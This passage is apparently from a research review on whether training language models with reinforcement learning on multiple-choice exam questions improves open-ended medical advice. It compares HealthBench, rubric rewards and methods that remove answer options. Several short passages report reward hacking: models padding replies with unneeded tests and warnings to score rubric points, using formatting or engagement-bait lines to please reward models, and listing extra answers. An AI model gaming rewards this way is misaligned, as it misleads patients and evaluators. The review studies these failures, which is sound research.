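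Replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics problems, compared with 12.7 when they were web questions. Correct responses to a mathematics problem differ little in quality, so even a reward that covers the whole response can barely distinguish between them. The same presumably applies to exam questions that ask for a letter.

All these conversation scores come from LLM judges. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B for the main results and had Gemini 3.8 Flash regrade three of the models. Gemini's scores were much lower, at 8.9% on AlpacaEval for the mathematics run and 21.9% for the chat run, but they put the two in the same order. Gemini did not regrade the base model, so the estimate of the size of the transfer depends on one judge. The judge and the reward model may also give high scores to some of the same features, which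 would favor the runs that used the reward model. The chat run still led the mathematics run by 77.0% to 62.8% on Arena-Hard after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, so longer or more heavily formatted answers don't explain the difference.

This is indirect evidence about multiple-choice training, because the mathematics problems and most of the web questions had no answer options. A model has to write out its solution to a mathematics problem, and may learn something about explaining itself by doing so. It gets less of that practice from choosing a letter, so transfer from exam questions could well be smaller.

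### How much of the gain is learning to be an assistant?

A base model has learned to continue text rather than answer requests, so it may ramble, repeat itself or fail to stop. Any training that rewards a finished answer should reduce these faults. Consistent with this, the gain from mathematics training was far smaller in a model that already followed instructions.

| Starting model | Test | Before | Mathematics with verifier | Chat with reward model |
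|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | Arena-Hard | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2% | 35.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | Arena-Hard | 45.6% | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | Arena-Hard | 26.0% | 27.2% | 45.9% |

The Llama model gained 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. It gained only about three points on MATH500, so it had less improvement to carry over. But chat training raised its Arena-Hard score by about 20 points, so it had plenty of room to improve there.

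One experiment by Yin and colleagues avoids the change of model family. They started with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 after its chat training and trained it further on mathematics with the verifier. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, while its Arena-Hard score hardly changed (79.4% to 80.2%). Further training on web questions with a verifier changed each score by no more than about a point. Neither kind of verifiable training clearly improved this model's conversation, which was already good.

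Learning to stop explains only part of the original gain. The base model hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of the Arena-Hard prompts, and the mathematics-trained model on 3.2%. If the base model lost every comparison in which it hit the limit, it must have won about 36% of the others. At that rate, finishing its answers as often as the trained model would alone have raised its score from 26.5% to about 34%. The trained model scored 64.2%, so most of the gain must come from other changes, such as keeping to the request or reasoning better.

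*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that reasoning skills learned from verifiable rewards don't generalize well to tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals, on the evidence that models trained on mathematics score below ordinary assistants. But the paper also reports scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without this training, which allow a rough before-and-after comparison. WildBench scores replies to real users' requests on a scale from −100 to 100.

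| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (reinforcement learning on mathematics) | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat, reasoning first | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

Mathematics training greatly improved the base model's scores and brought it close to the developer's own assistant on AlpacaEval. It still scored well below a model trained on chat, so whether the training looks successful depends on the comparison. The table can't give an exact figure for transfer, because a different team trained SimpleRL-Zoo and the prompts may have differed, but it is consistent with the results of Yin and colleagues.

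Bhaskar and colleagues also found that reasoning improves conversation when the reply itself is rewarded. They trained matched pairs of models against the same reward model, with one model in each pair reasoning before it replied. In the pair trained from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the reasoning model scored 50.4 on WildBench and the other scored 42.0. Reasoning is therefore unlikely to be why mathematics-trained models are weak at conversation. More likely, their training didn't reward the qualities that readers look for in a reply.

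### Do the gains reach other subjects?

Medical advice differs from mathematics in subject as well as length. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of subject by comparing 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes medicine, law and finance. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

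A few extreme results strongly influence those averages. Outside their training subjects, three models lost more than 23 points each and one gained 24. The median change was a loss of about 2.5 points, and six of the 18 models improved.

Some of the extreme results probably reflect answers in the wrong format. One model, Skywork-o1-Open, scored 64.2% before training and 7.1% afterwards on TabFact, where the task is to judge whether a statement about a table is true. Random guesses would be right about half the time, so the lower score suggests that the model stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read.

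These models also differ in their training methods and data, so Hu and colleagues trained one small model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, in three separate runs with the same GRPO settings. Each run used 40,000 problems, with one run on mathematics, one on programming, and one on other subjects with short answers that a program could match. The table gives some of the results.

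| Test | Before | Mathematics training | Programming training | Knowledge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

None of the three runs produced a statistically significant overall gain outside its own subject area, and the mathematics and programming runs made performance there significantly worse. In the knowledge run, which is the closest to exam training, the average training reward rose by 71%, but accuracy fell on two tests of knowledge, MedQA and FinBench, and barely changed on a third, LegalBench. Hu and colleagues suggest that tasks in medicine, law and finance have less in common with one another than mathematics problems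 do, so practice on some of them helps little with the rest.

The model was weak for this purpose, since its MedQA score of 26% is close to guessing. Hu and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics, and its MedQA accuracy rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught it much medicine, so the training must mostly have helped it use or report what it already knew. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* evaluated more than 20 reasoning models on tasks including planning by agents, and found that most gains in mathematics did not carry over to other kinds of task, though gains from reinforcement learning carried over better than those from supervised training.

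Hu and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers, not advice or conversation. Their results give a reason to doubt that gains in one subject will spread to another.

### How a rubric scores health advice

Most of the direct evidence on health advice comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations in which the model must write the next reply. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context, and following instructions. Language models generated most of the conversations. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 harder conversations. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional as a separate set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians, about a third of which are deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

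Each criterion is worth a number of points, which can be negative. The score is

score = points from all criteria that the reply meets / total of the positive points

Suppose a rubric for the pregnant woman's case gives 10 points for naming a safe antibiotic and 5 each for a urine culture, a question about allergies, and a list of warning signs. It deducts 10 for recommending doxycycline. Replying only "nitrofurantoin" would earn 10 of the 25 points, or 40%. A reply that covers everything but also offers doxycycline as an alternative would earn 15, or 60%. A model could give either reply and still get full marks on the original exam question by answering E.

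### Exam questions and health conversations

In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on different kinds of medical data. One run used 10,000 difficult multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and rewarded the model for choosing the right option. Another used 10,000 open-ended tasks with rubrics, and a third used both sets. GPT-5 Chat wrote the open-ended tasks and their rubrics from published case reports. In one task, the model must write a letter referring a patient with a swollen artery to a surgeon. The rubric gives credit for explaining why her poor kidney function is a reason to avoid a scan with contrast dye, and deducts points for inventing medical history.

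| Training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | MedBullets | MMLU-Pro, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.1 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 41.2 | 11.7 |
| Multiple choice | 24.2 | 3.2 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 24.8 |
| Rubrics | 63.7 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 67.0 | 12.5 |
| Both | 65.4 | 39.1 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 24.9 |

Multiple-choice training more than doubled the model's MedBullets score and nearly doubled its MMLU-Pro score, but it raised its HealthBench score by only 2.1 points. Rubric training, which rewarded the same model for the quality of its advice, raised the HealthBench score by 41.6 points, about 20 times as much.

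On all three exams, the model trained on multiple choice beat the ordinary chat version of Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had trained as a general assistant. On MedBullets, for example, it scored 64.5 to the chat version's 56.6. But it gave much worse advice, scoring 24.2 on HealthBench against the chat version's 45.9.

Training transferred more from advice to exams than from exams to advice. Rubric training produced 42% as much gain as multiple-choice training on MedBullets and 66% as much on MMLU-Pro, but almost none on MedXpertQA, the hardest of the three exams. Some of these gains probably come from learning the required answer format.

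Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about multiple choice. One is that the model could learn from responses written by GPT-5 Chat as well as from the reward. A GPT-5 Chat response was used in an update only if it earned a higher reward than every attempt by the model. On a multiple-choice question, this means GPT-5 Chat had answered correctly and the model never had. These examples could have improved the model's writing as well as its choices, yet its HealthBench score hardly changed.

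The required answer format may have lowered the score. Chen and colleagues say that in the multiple-choice task, the model gives only the chosen option, inside a marker for the final answer. A model with that habit might answer a worried parent in a few words and miss most of the criteria, even if it had the knowledge to give good advice. AlphaMed scored low on short answers but improved when prompted to reason, which suggests that such habits can keep a model from using knowledge it has. Response lengths or a few sample replies would show whether this happened here, but the paper gives neither for this run.

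The rubric-trained model also had an advantage on HealthBench. Its training followed HealthBench's scoring method, and the grader in training was a small model trained on grades from GPT-4.1, which also graded the test. Part of the 41.6-point gain may therefore come from learning what GPT-4.1 scores highly. That would exaggerate the benefit of rubric training, but it doesn't explain why multiple-choice training achieved so little.

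Yin and colleagues also used a Qwen3 base model but saw much larger transfer from mathematics. The tests may explain some of the difference, because AlpacaEval measures only which of two replies a judge prefers, while HealthBench scores replies on whether they include particular facts and precautions. The training tasks also differed, since Yin and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, which is more like writing an explanation than choosing an option is. Separating these causes would require training the same model on exam questions with and without written reasoning, then testing both versions on both benchmarks.

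Multiple-choice questions may be more useful alongside open-ended tasks. Adding them to the rubric data raised the HealthBench score from 63.7 to 65.4 and the score on the hard subset from 36.6 to 39.1. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the two rewards complement each other. But the combined run had twice as many training examples, and 10,000 more open-ended tasks might have helped as much or more. Chen and colleagues report a single run of each kind, so random variation could also explain a difference of about two points.

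### Before and after rubric training

Other studies confirm that rewarding the whole reply can greatly improve health advice, even in models that already follow instructions. *ConRub-Med* (2026) used rubrics to train a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen3 on open-ended medical questions. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose by 32.7 points to about 39. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, rose by 17.4 points, although the training was about medicine. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 graded its own replies to the easier HealthBench conversations and learned from those grades. It then scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on the hard ones.

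The second result is weaker evidence of general improvement, because the model practiced on conversations and rubrics from the same benchmark it was tested on. It could have learned both to give better advice and to include what HealthBench's physicians like to see in a reply, such as a recommendation to seek urgent care. *ClinAlign* (2026) takes its training questions from real users of online platforms, which should make it harder for a model to succeed by learning one benchmark's grading criteria.

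The finished HuatuoGPT-3 models show that a model can be better than another at medical advice but worse at exam questions. The larger, 27-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 multiple-choice questions and about 40,000 rubric tasks. Its score on HealthBench Professional, which tests advice, rose from 33.3 to 71.4, compared with 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. On MedXpertQA, which uses exam questions, it scored 48.1, compared with 64.4 for GPT-6 Astra. Because the model trained on both kinds of data, we can't tell from these scores what the multiple-choice questions contributed.

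Large gains on a rubric don't always mean equally large gains for patients. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated its analysis of reward hacking on HealthBench and found the same patterns as in its main experiments, though weaker. About 76% of the criteria in that analysis reward the presence of something in the reply, and 22.5% reward the absence of something. A model can therefore gain points by mentioning more tests and warnings, including some the person asking doesn't need.

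HealthBench Professional corrects for this by adjusting the score for length:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

The correction for length takes nearly 12 more points, on a 100-point scale, from a reply of 6,000 characters than from one of 2,000. Chen and colleagues applied it to HealthBench Professional scores but not to HealthBench scores. It would have favored short replies from the run trained only on multiple choice, but they didn't report a Professional score for that run.

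Reward models have similar weaknesses. Bhaskar and colleagues tested what their models had learned to exploit. The models that replied without reasoning overused surface features such as bullet lists, while those that reasoned first used subtler tricks, such as lines designed to keep the user engaged. Multiple-choice rewards are much harder to exploit in these ways because they depend only on the chosen letter, but they miss most of what makes advice good.

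### Asking questions and revising a diagnosis

Patients seldom give a doctor all the facts at the start, so the doctor has to decide what to ask next and when to stop asking. Exam questions give a model no practice at this, and HealthBench tests it only slightly. A reply can earn rubric points for asking about allergies, but the conversation ends with that reply, so the model never has to use the patient's answer.

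Two studies tested transfer in the opposite direction by training models to gather information and then giving them exams. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a diagnostic task that required it to look for evidence. The model's accuracy went from 53.5% to 52.5% on the English MedQA exam and from 82.8% to 82.9% on the Chinese version. The training used a single task and a limited number of cases, so the model could learn little new medicine from it.

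*Doctor-R1* (2025) trained a model to question patients over several turns, and its accuracy on 200 medical exam questions rose from 70% to 85%. A gain that large is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions. The two studies used different training methods, so they don't contradict each other. But the first shows that a model can be trained to seek evidence with no visible change in its exam score, so a developer who looked only at MedQA couldn't tell whether the training had worked.

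Many medical models offer no evidence either way. *Fleming-R1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning for expert-level medical reasoning, but reports only closed-ended tests. One of them, JMED, comes from real conversations between doctors and patients at an online hospital, which its creators turned into questions with 21 options, including "none of the above", so the model still only has to choose an answer. *KMed-31B Technical Report* covers both health conversations and exams, but final scores alone can't show whether multiple-choice training improved the conversations.

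*ROUNDS* found that models often gave up a correct diagnosis when told that clinicians disagreed, but it too compared finished models, so it can't show how exam training affects this tendency. Exam training might reduce it by giving a model firmer knowledge, or increase it by teaching the model that one of the suggestions it is given is always right. Challenging one model in this way before and after training it only on multiple-choice questions could show which effect occurs.

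## Which changes to the questions or the reward improve transfer?

The best-supported change is to remove the options from at least some of the training questions and reward the model for answers it produces itself. In the experiment by Liu, Li and colleagues, this changed a loss in open-ended accuracy into a gain. The method works for questions with one short answer, such as the name of a drug. Treatment plans and advice have no such answer, so improving them requires a reward based on more of the reply.

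### How developers remove the options

Several developers now routinely remove the options from multiple-choice questions. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes turning them into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to prevent guessing, for a set of 100,000 science and mathematics problems. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes the same step to reduce reward hacking, for a pool of about 80,000 problems with images.

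*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers collected more than a million problems with images, mostly in mathematics, and deleted the answer options. Before reinforcement learning began, the model answered each question 16 times. The developers dropped questions it never got right, questions it got right more than 75% of the time, and questions it could answer without the image. They also dropped questions with several parts and questions whose answer was a complex phrase, because their checker turns each answer into a mathematical expression and compares it with the reference.

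Deleting the options before measuring difficulty kept lucky guesses from making questions far beyond the model's ability look suitably hard. But the filter also discards many questions that the model would get right only occasionally and might have learned from.

Medical questions are harder to convert. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) started with 192,000 exam questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and ended with 40,000 open-ended ones. Its developers excluded questions that ask for the incorrect option or have several correct answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rest. They also selected for difficulty, so 40,000 out of 192,000 isn't the share of exam questions that can be converted. In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) deleted the answer options without rewriting the questions. They discarded questions that make no sense without the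 options, such as one that asks which of the following is a way to file taxes, and open-ended questions with reference answers longer than ten words.

These exclusions remove many of the questions that most resemble open-ended judgment. For example, a careful developer would drop the question about the pregnant woman because it has more than one acceptable answer. ReVeL can keep such questions, but only by showing the model the options again.

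Removing the options also means the model no longer practices working out why each distractor is wrong. Guo and colleagues got better results from improving the distractors than from removing the options, but mostly on multiple-choice exams.

### Testing the conversion by itself

Akter and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that change only the question format within a larger training mixture. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO, then repeated the run with the options removed from the multiple-choice questions. These made up about half the mixture, and the rest were open-ended questions, mostly mathematics.

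| Test | Half multiple-choice | All open-ended | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.2% | 74.6% | +1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.8% | 54.4% | −0.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.1% | 39.1% | +1.0 |
| AGIEval | 60.0% | 59.3% | −0.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 26.5% | 29.2% | +2.6 |
| MATH-500 | 77.0% | 76.6% | −0.4 |
| AMC23 | 60.0% | 65.0% | +5.0 |
| Average | 55.7% | 56.9% | +1.2 |

Scores rose on only four of the seven tasks, though the paper describes an improvement on nearly all of them. AMC23 has 40 competition problems, so its five-point gain is two more correct answers. Without AMC23, the average gain is 0.6 points.

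The first five tests are wholly or mostly multiple-choice. Only MATH-500 and AMC23 require free-form answers, and scores on those two moved in opposite directions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be trained without answer options and still do well on multiple-choice exams, as Liu, Li and colleagues also found. It provides little evidence that conversion improves free-form answers when the training mixture already contains a lot of open-ended mathematics.

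In medicine, however, *Lingshu* (2025) reports no average gain from reinforcement learning on a mix of question formats. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter medical model on 100,000 examples, most of which had definite answers. They converted multiple-choice questions whose answer was a word or phrase into open-ended ones until the two formats were roughly balanced, and limited yes-or-no questions to 5% of the set. Average accuracy on seven medical image benchmarks was 61.8% before reinforcement learning and 61.5% after it. The largest gain on any benchmark was 0.7 points. The largest loss was 1.6 points, on the multiple-choice benchmark OmniMedVQA.

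The developers suspect that the model was misreading images, which practice at reasoning in words would not fix. The conversion was not enough to produce an overall gain, but without a second run that kept all the answer options, we can't tell whether it helped, hurt or made no difference.

Removing the options also makes answers harder to grade. Akter and colleagues found that models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with only the letter averaged 54.5% across the seven tests, while models that also had to write out the option's text averaged 53.3%. They attribute the difference to exact string matching. If the reference is "(A) Sky is blue" and the model writes that the sky is generally blue most times, it gets no reward. An open-ended question has no letter to match, so a checker this strict would reject even more correct answers. A looser checker can be worse, as Taveekitworachai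 and colleagues found when their model learned to give several answers where only one belonged.

### Mixing formats

A developer can keep some multiple-choice questions and add open-ended ones. The multiple-choice questions still provide distractors and can be graded by checking a letter, which takes little compute, while the open-ended ones give the model practice at answering in words. In the experiment by Liu, Li and colleagues, adding open-ended questions was enough to remove the performance loss from multiple-choice training.

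Results from Akter and colleagues suggest why a mixture of datasets is safer than a single one. They trained the same base model on one dataset at a time for 250 steps. Training only on multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training set lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 48.3% to 22.0%, on AMC23 from 40% to 5%, and even on MMLU's own test from 74.2% to 69.8%. Training only on NVIDIA's generated multiple-choice questions raised MATH-500 accuracy to 54.2% and lowered AMC23 accuracy to 35%. Both datasets were multiple-choice, so the format alone can't explain the large losses from training on MMLU.

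Training on a mixture of the two multiple-choice sets and open-ended questions raised MATH-500 accuracy to 72.2%, compared with 68.6% for the open-ended questions alone. The comparison isn't exact, because the model probably also trained for longer on the mixture. Still, open-ended questions made up only a quarter of the mixture, and that seems to have been enough to prevent the collapse.

The best-controlled evidence on mixing question formats comes from supervised training, in which a model learns from worked examples instead of rewards. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions. They first screened the questions with four language models, keeping only those that at least three models agreed had a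 unique answer, made sense without the options and could be graded automatically. This left 11,842 questions, each with three wordings in every format.

They trained the 9-billion-parameter GLM4 on several versions of this set. In the mixed version, 30% of the questions appeared in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice, so just under half of the training examples were not multiple-choice. A control run used the same number of examples, all multiple-choice. The test used different questions, each worded three ways, and a model got credit for a question if it answered at least two of the wordings correctly.

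| Training | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only, same size as the mixture | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| Mixture, 30% of questions in all formats | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| All questions in all formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% |

Multiple-choice training raised multiple-choice accuracy by 5.5 points and left open-ended accuracy unchanged. The mixture raised open-ended accuracy by 4.1 points with the same number of examples, so the gain came from the extra formats, not from more training. The last row shows a better result, but that run used about twice as many examples as the mixture.

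Liu, Zheng and colleagues also tried expanding only the questions on which the untrained model's accuracy varied most between formats. Open-ended accuracy was again 30.7%, no better than when they chose questions at random.

Some of the improvement probably comes from practice with the test's question styles. On BIG-Bench Hard, an outside collection of reasoning tasks, the order is the same but the differences are much smaller. Open-ended accuracy there was 23.4% before training, 22.3% after multiple-choice training, 23.5% after the random mixture and 24.6% after training on everything.

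This evidence bears indirectly on reinforcement learning. Mixing multiple-choice and open-ended questions could help less under RLVR when the questions are hard, because the model would seldom produce a correct open-ended answer to reward. On easier questions, the main benefit may be that the model keeps answering in words.

### Turning advice into a choice

Advice has no reference answer to match, but people can often tell which of two replies is better. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2025) uses such judgments to create a reward that a program can check. Each question consists of a request and two replies from an existing preference dataset, which labels one reply as better. The model sees the replies in random order, reasons about which is better, and then answers A or B. It earns a reward of 1 for picking the preferred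 reply and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the request comes from the pregnant woman and both replies recommend nitrofurantoin. One includes a question about allergies and advice to return at once if she develops a fever. The other includes a statement that a fever is nothing to worry about. A model can't use the exam answer alone to tell which reply is better. It has to detect the dangerous reassurance, and it can apply the same standard when planning its own reply. Exam options contain only drug names, so choosing between them gives no practice at judging the rest of a reply.

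The training still never asks the model to write the reply. When Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained on comparisons alone, the responses stayed very short. They therefore added about 1,000 ordinary requests, for which the model writes a reply and a reward model scores it. The full objective is

expected reward for the right letter + 0.1 × expected score from the reward model

Researchers trained three models with GRPO on about 20,000 comparisons and tested them on seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following. As a baseline, they trained other copies of the models on about 20,000 ordinary requests, using a reward model to score the responses. The table gives average scores for the main model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

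| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.66 |
| Direct preference optimization on the pairs of replies | 33.77 |
| Reward model, requests taken from the pairs | 33.85 |
| Comparisons, plus about 1,000 requests taken from the pairs | 35.60 |
| Reward model, general requests | 37.47 |
| Comparisons, plus about 1,000 general requests | 40.76 |

The headline gain of 3.29 points is the difference between the last two rows. Nearly half of it comes from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. The advantage was 1.75 points when both methods used requests from the same dataset. It was 2.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.5 for an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, which improved on four of the seven benchmarks.

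### Is it the format or the data?

The comparisons include the preference dataset's labels for which of two replies is better, which the reward-model runs did not include. To test whether these labels explain the gain, Zhang, Ding and colleagues used the same pairs for direct preference optimization, which raised the average by only 1.1 points. The labels alone are therefore not enough to produce the gain, at least when a model learns from them this way.

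This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question format, because direct preference optimization also trains the model on fixed replies that others wrote, while GRPO has it try out its own. A better control would train a new reward model on the same 20,000 pairs and use it to score replies written by the model being trained. Both runs would then use the same labels and the same kind of reinforcement learning, but only one would turn the task into a choice. The paper doesn't report such a run.

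The 1,000 added requests are a bigger problem for the claim. The two comparison runs in the table differed only in where these requests came from, yet the run with general requests scored 5.2 points higher, which is more than the headline advantage over reward-model training. Zhang, Ding and colleagues don't report how much the 1,000 general requests would help on their own. The effect could be large, since Yin and colleagues greatly improved a base model's conversation with about that many chat requests. It would probably be smaller for a distilled reasoning model, which has less to learn about replying to requests.

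Spurious rewards are also especially common with only two options. In an example from Zhang, Ding and colleagues, the model compares two recipes for herb tea, concludes that the first is better, and then answers B. The prompt gave conflicting instructions about how to label the answers, which may explain the error. But if the dataset preferred the second recipe, the model would have earned full reward even though its reasoning favored the first.

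Training on questions whose options are whole replies is still promising, because the options resemble what the model will later write. But none of the seven benchmarks tests medical advice, and the evidence so far doesn't separate the benefit of comparing replies from the benefit of practice at writing them.

### Rewarding the key points of a reply

Another approach lets the model write its own reply and checks it against good examples. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o-mini list the key points a reply should cover and extract short keywords for each from up to three reference replies. GPT-4o-mini also wrote small programs to check style, such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score, and calculating it during training requires no language model.

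For each key point, the content score divides the number of reference keywords that appear in the right order by the length of the longer keyword list. Suppose the keywords for the pregnant woman's follow-up are "urine culture", "fever" and "flank pain". A reply that mentions the culture and then fever scores 2/3, but one that mentions them in the reverse order scores 1/3, although the advice may be just as good. A reply that recommends fosfomycin gets no credit for the drug unless one of the references also recommends it. Keyword matching also can't distinguish recommending a drug from warning against it.

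The method did well despite these flaws. With 10,000 training requests, it raised the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5's average score on five benchmarks of open-ended instructions from 41.0 to 46.4, compared with 44.5 for training with a reward model. It raised the base model's average from 11.6 to 39.8, compared with 37.2 when a language model provided the reward by scoring replies against checklists. These are general benchmarks, so they don't show whether keyword rewards would improve medical advice, where a single wrong statement can matter more than several correct ones.

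### Rewarding several diagnoses

Rewarding a single answer also teaches a model to commit to one, even when the evidence supports several. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to give three different diagnoses in one response and rewarded it for each correct one. The list always has three entries, so the model can't increase its reward by making the list longer, as some of the models trained by Taveekitworachai and colleagues did.

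Puri and colleagues trained a model on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a set of simulated patients, each with a list of plausible diagnoses. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to give one diagnosis, then either sampled it three times or asked it for three diagnoses at once.

| Training and use | Correct diagnoses per set of three | First or single diagnosis correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
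| No training, asked for three | 0.31 | 24% | 1,131 |
| One diagnosis, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| One diagnosis, asked for three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Three diagnoses | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |

The paper also gives a formula that would make the figures in the second column the share of diagnoses that are correct. That can't be right for the last row, because the second and third diagnoses would then have to be correct over 95% of the time, while the first was correct only 42% of the time. If the figures are counts instead, even the best set contained fewer than one correct diagnosis on average.

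The model trained on sets found more correct diagnoses than a single-answer model sampled three times, and used 43% fewer tokens. The single-answer model often repeated itself, giving about four different diagnoses in 30 attempts at a case, compared with about eight for the model trained on sets.

The model trained with the new reward was less accurate on its first diagnosis, at 42% compared with 50% for the single-answer model. But the single-answer model also fell to 42% when asked for three diagnoses at once, so the drop may come from writing a list rather than from the new reward. A doctor who wants several possibilities to investigate might accept the lower accuracy, but a patient who reads only the first diagnosis would be more likely to get a wrong answer.

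Puri and colleagues also trained models to state a confidence for each diagnosis. The reward then becomes

number of correct diagnoses − average of (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. Suppose a model treating the pregnant woman lists nitrofurantoin with confidence 0.8, fosfomycin with 0.6 and doxycycline with 0.1. If the reference accepts the first two, the reward is 2 − (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01)/3 = 1.93. The model earns credit for both suitable drugs and loses little for doxycycline, because it gave that drug a low confidence.

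This reward nearly eliminated overconfidence. For the first diagnosis, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 34 percentage points after ordinary single-answer training, 16 after training on sets, and 1 after training on sets with confidences. Adding a confidence reward to single-answer training reduced the gap to 2 points and gave the highest single-diagnosis accuracy, 55%.

Both kinds of training used cases without options, so the experiment compares two open-ended rewards and doesn't measure transfer from multiple choice. DDXPlus covers only 49 conditions, and the checker requires an exact match. After 25,000 cases, a model could have learned most of the accepted names, which would make the task more like choosing from a memorized list than a real consultation is.

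The table compares these changes with the improved distractors of Guo and colleagues.

| Change | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the options | Open-ended accuracy rose by 5.5 to 6.7 points in the study by Liu, Li and colleagues | Excludes or misgrades questions with several good answers |
| Mix formats | Open-ended accuracy rose by 4.1 points in the study by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, and by none with multiple choice alone | The controlled test used supervised training |
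| Improve the distractors | Guo and colleagues found gains of 1.7 and 2.5 points over the original questions | No open-ended test |
| Choose between written replies | Zhang, Ding and colleagues found gains of 0.5 to 3.3 points over reward-model training | Also depends on about 1,000 requests scored by a reward model |
| Reward key points | Jiang and colleagues found a gain of 1.9 points over a reward model for a 7-billion-parameter assistant | Keywords miss valid alternatives and can't detect harmful advice |
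| Reward several answers | Puri and colleagues found 0.79 correct diagnoses per set, up from 0.62 | The first diagnosis was less accurate |
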